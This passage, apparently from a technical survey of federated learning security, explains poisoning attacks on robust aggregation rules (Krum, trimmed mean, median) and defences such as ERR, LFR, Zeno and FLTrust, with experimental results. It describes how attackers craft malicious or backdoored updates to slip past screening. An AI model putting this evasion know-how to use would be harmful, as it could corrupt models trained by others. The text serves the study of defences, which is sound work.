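Most of the defences described so far require access to the training data, which the defender does not have in federated learning. Many devices, such as phones or hospital computers, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to the devices. Each device trains it further on its own data and sends back the resulting change in the parameters (its update), and the server combines the updates into a new model.

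The server can therefore test how an update affects the model, but not how a single training point does. If a device holds 600 images and six are poisoned, the server has to accept or reject the effect of all 600 together. This resembles the source-by-source testing of Baracaldo and colleagues, with each device as a source. However, a compromised device doesn't have to train on any data, because the attacker can make it send any numbers. If the server simply averages the updates, one such device is enough to control the result.

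### Combining rules and attacks on them

Instead of averaging, a server can use a combining rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, attacked several of these rules, including the following:

- **Krum** uses only one update, the one that lies closest to its nearest neighbours among the others.
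- **Trimmed mean** treats each parameter separately, discarding a set number of the highest and lowest values and averaging the rest.
- **Median** takes the middle value of each parameter.

("Byzantine" is the field's term for devices that may misbehave in any way.)

The attacker estimates whether each parameter would rise or fall without the attack, then tries to push it as far as possible the other way. Let *s* list these directions as +1 or −1, and let *w* and *w′* be the combined models without and with the attack. The attacker chooses the compromised devices' updates to maximise

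$$s^{\top}(w - w')$$

Against Krum, the compromised devices send nearly identical updates. Each then has many close neighbours, so Krum is likely to choose one of them.

Compromised devices can attack trimmed mean by sending values just outside the honest range. Suppose eight honest devices send the values 1 to 8 for one parameter, and the server discards the two highest and two lowest and averages the rest. The trimmed mean is 4.5. If two compromised devices also send 9, the server discards both 9s but now keeps the 7 and the 8, so the trimmed mean rises to 5.5.

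These weaknesses persist. In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025), an attack of this kind raised trimmed mean's error rate on clothing images from 21% to 47%.

### Comparing the combined model with and without an update

Fang and colleagues added a screening step before the combining rule. For each update *i*, the server computes one combined model *w* from all the updates and another, *w₋ᵢ*, from all except *i*, then compares the two on a small validation set.

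Error-rate-based rejection (ERR) is RONI with an update in place of a training point. Loss-function-based rejection (LFR) uses the loss instead, an idea taken from TRIM. If *E* is the share of validation examples a model mislabels and *L* is its loss on them, the impacts are

$$\text{ERR}_i = E(w) - E(w_{-i}), \qquad \text{LFR}_i = L(w) - L(w_{-i})$$

The server drops the *c* updates with the largest impacts and combines the rest, where *c* is an upper limit on the number of compromised devices. The researchers assume the server knows this limit. The server has no rejection threshold, so it drops *c* updates every round, even when nobody is attacking.

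The loss can change even when no predicted label does. The loss here is cross-entropy, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. If that probability falls from 0.70 to 0.69, the predicted label stays the same, but the loss rises from 0.357 to 0.371. The error rate, with 100 validation examples, can change only in steps of one percentage point. One update among 100 will often change no labels, so many updates tie at an ERR impact of zero. The server then has no good way to choose among them.

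### What ERR and LFR stopped

Fang and colleagues tested both defences with logistic regression on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The attacker controlled 20 of the 100 devices and knew only the data and models on those 20. The server had 100 validation images. The table gives the final model's test error. "Both" means the server dropped any update that either ERR or LFR rejected.

| Combining rule and defence | No attack | Attack built for Krum | Attack built for trimmed mean |
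|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14% | 72% | 13% |
| Krum, ERR | 14% | 62% | 13% |
| Krum, LFR | 14% | 58% | 14% |
| Krum, both | 14% | 48% | 14% |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 15% | 23% |
| Trimmed mean, ERR | 12% | 17% | 21% |
| Trimmed mean, LFR | 12% | 18% | 12% |
| Trimmed mean, both | 12% | 18% | 12% |
| Median | 13% | 17% | 19% |
| Median, ERR | 13% | 21% | 25% |
| Median, LFR | 13% | 20% | 13% |
| Median, both | 13% | 19% | 14% |

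LFR completely undid the trimmed-mean attack on two of the combining rules, while ERR barely helped one and made the other worse. This may be because each compromised update does some harm that the server can measure separately, as in the example where leaving out one of the two 9s lowers the trimmed mean from 5.5 to 5. With 20 compromised devices, each one's share of the harm is much smaller, but it can still change the loss when it is too small to change the error rate.

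Neither defence did much to protect Krum from the attack designed against it, probably because of the same masking that hides duplicated poisons from RONI. If the server leaves out one of 20 nearly identical updates, Krum can select another, and the combined model hardly changes.

The error was higher with the defence than without it in nine of the 18 combinations of attack and defence. Fang and colleagues explain that the server may be removing honest updates. Removing 20 of them does no measurable harm when there is no attack, but during an attack it gives the compromised devices a larger share of the remaining updates.

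The attacks were designed to beat the combining rules, not ERR or LFR. An attacker who expected the screening could test updates on similar data before sending them, so these results probably overstate the protection.

The researchers also tried keeping the combined model from the round with the lowest test error instead of the one from the last round. For a neural network, this reduced the error from 28% to 11% under the median rule, but only from 75% to 69% under Krum. A server could also reject any combined model that fails validation, but *FLShield* (2023) warns that an attacker could then block training by making the model fail in every round.

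### Testing each update alone

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, had already proposed a rule that avoids the masking problem. The server applies each update to the current model by itself, so other compromised updates can't hide its effect. If *x* is the current model's parameters, *u* the gradient a device sends and *γ* the size of the training step, the device's score is

$$\text{score}(u) = f(x) - f(x - \gamma u) - \rho\lVert u\rVert^2$$

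Here *f* is the loss on a small random sample of data. The first two terms measure how much the update lowers that loss. The last term, weighted by *ρ*, penalises large updates because honest updates can more easily cancel out a small harmful one. The server drops the *b* updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest. It draws a new sample after the updates arrive, so an attacker can't tailor an update to that sample.

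In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 20 simulated devices, the sample had only four images. When 12 devices were faulty, Zeno was the only rule tested with which the model kept learning in every experiment. Krum and median assume that most devices are honest, while Zeno needs only one honest device, as long as *b* is at least the number of faulty ones.

However, the faults were crude. Some devices trained on systematically wrong labels, and others reversed the signs of their gradients. Xie and colleagues didn't test an attack designed to get a good score. Their convergence proof concerns average loss, so it doesn't rule out an update that trains the model normally while planting a backdoor.

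### Comparing directions

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server its own small training set, called the root dataset, usually with 100 clean examples. In each round, the server trains on it to produce its own update *g₀*, then treats each device's update *gᵢ* as follows:

1. Compute a trust score from the angle between the two updates, setting it to zero if they point in opposing directions:

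$$TS_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{g_i^{\top} g_0}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right)$$

2. Rescale *gᵢ* to the same length as *g₀*.
3. Average the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score.

The method is related to the tests that measure accuracy on held-out data, although the server never measures it. In the experiments, the server took one training step per round, so *g₀* pointed in the direction that most quickly lowers the loss on a batch of root examples. The trust score is therefore a rescaled version of the gradient product described earlier, and it estimates whether a device's update would lower the loss on the root data.

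The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with 20 of 100 devices compromised. The attack built for FLTrust assumes that the attacker knows everything, including the server's own update. The backdoor's success rate is the share of images with the trigger that the model gave the attacker's label.

| Attack and measure | Plain average | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, error | 16% | 54% | 24% | 25% | 18% |
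| Built for Krum, error | 24% | 90% | 52% | 64% | 18% |
| Built for trimmed mean, error | 81% | 51% | 72% | 75% | 20% |
| Built for FLTrust, error | 90% | 58% | 69% | 82% | 20% |
| Backdoor, error | 90% | 44% | 22% | 25% | 18% |
| Backdoor, success rate | 100% | 7% | 96% | 96% | 2% |

Across six datasets, no indiscriminate attack raised FLTrust's error more than four percentage points above that of plain averaging without an attack. The root dataset was too small to train an accurate model on its own. In one MNIST experiment, a model trained only on the root dataset had an error of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

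### Updates that pass the tests

FLTrust kept the backdoor's success rate at 3% or less on all six datasets. But the attack multiplies each malicious update by the number of devices so that it dominates the average, and FLTrust's rescaling cancels the multiplication. When Cao and colleagues removed the rescaling on MNIST, the same attack raised the error on ordinary images to 94%. The low success rates therefore don't show that clean root examples can reveal a backdoor whose trigger they don't contain. The attack designed for FLTrust aimed only at general errors, so the experiments don't measure how well a backdoor designed for it would work.

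*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) presents a targeted attack designed to pass a check on validation accuracy. The server accepted an update if its validation accuracy was within 10% of the combined model's. The attacker trains the malicious update to mislabel the target while performing well on the compromised device's ordinary data. The training objective also keeps the parameter changes statistically similar to those of honest devices. The disguised update passed in 10 of 15 rounds, while a simpler version of the attack never passed.

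A 10% tolerance is generous, and ERR would not give the attacker a fixed margin. But ERR drops only the worst *c* updates, so a malicious update that performs as well as a typical honest one could still be accepted.

In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) tested FLTrust, but not ERR, LFR or Zeno, against newer indiscriminate attacks. In their own attack, the compromised devices don't communicate. Each one computes an honest update and then pushes it in the opposite direction. To avoid standing out, it bases the size of the push on how much the combined model has changed in recent rounds.

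With 20% of devices compromised, the attack reduced accuracy on MNIST by about 7 percentage points under FLTrust, and by 81 and 79 points under SignGuard and FLAME, two defences that filter out unusual updates. In the study's eight main tests, the stronger version of the attack reduced FLTrust's accuracy by between 1.8 and 8.8 points, and an older attack reduced it by 12 points in one test. FLTrust was the most reliable defence in the study, but some of these losses are larger than the four points that Cao and colleagues found.

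### Testing devices instead of data points

Screening updates requires much less computing than screening training points. With 100 devices, ERR needs 101 combined models per round, or 50,500 over the 500 rounds of the MNIST experiment, but the server doesn't have to train any of them. Using RONI with three pairs of sets to screen the 60,000 training images one at a time would require training more than 180,000 models. Zeno requires even less computing than ERR. Xie and colleagues estimated that the server did less computing per round than a single device.

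An update can also have a much larger effect than a training point, even when both have the same share. In a plain average of 100 updates, each counts for 1%, the same as one candidate email in a base training set of 100. But an update can combine the effects of hundreds of training points, and the attacker can enlarge it. These larger effects make crude attacks easy to detect.

An attacker can instead spread the damage over many rounds. Each round usually changes the model only a little, and the attacks by Fang and colleagues rely on small deviations accumulating. The model's training error kept falling during these attacks, so a server checking for a sudden rise would not have detected them. This is similar to using many weak poisons, except that the same compromised devices can contribute in every round.

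The number of devices can be a serious obstacle for the attacker. Controlling 20% of a million devices means infecting or faking 200,000 of them. Mouri and colleagues argue that coordinating so many would be impractical, so they designed an attack that needs no communication, though the attacker would still have to compromise the devices.

### Honest devices with unusual data

RONI can reject honest emails of an unfamiliar kind, and screening in federated learning has the same problem because devices often hold very different data. For example, the server may reject an honest update from a phone whose owner writes in a regional dialect. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that ERR and LFR slow the model's adaptation to new data. Xie and colleagues found it harder to tell faulty updates from honest ones when each device had different data.

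FLTrust has the same problem if the root dataset is unrepresentative. Using a dataset of shopping records with 100 classes, Mouri and colleagues varied the share of root examples that came from a single class. The last column gives the accuracy after their attack.

| Share of root data from one class | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73.9% | 65.1% |
| 50% | 68.5% | 58.3% |
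| 90% | 60.2% | 43.1% |

It may be hard to collect a representative root dataset without seeing users' data. Cao and colleagues mention that Google has asked employees to type on its Android keyboard to create such data. Mouri and colleagues object that a trusted root dataset conflicts with the principle that the server should not store any client data. Data from employees would avoid that conflict, but employees may not type like the users whose updates the server screens.

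Some systems also use secure aggregation, in which devices encrypt their updates so that the server can read only the combined result. This protects users' privacy, but *ByzSFL* (2025) notes that it complicates the usual checks on updates. Without additional cryptography, the server can't screen individual updates with ERR, LFR, Zeno or FLTrust.
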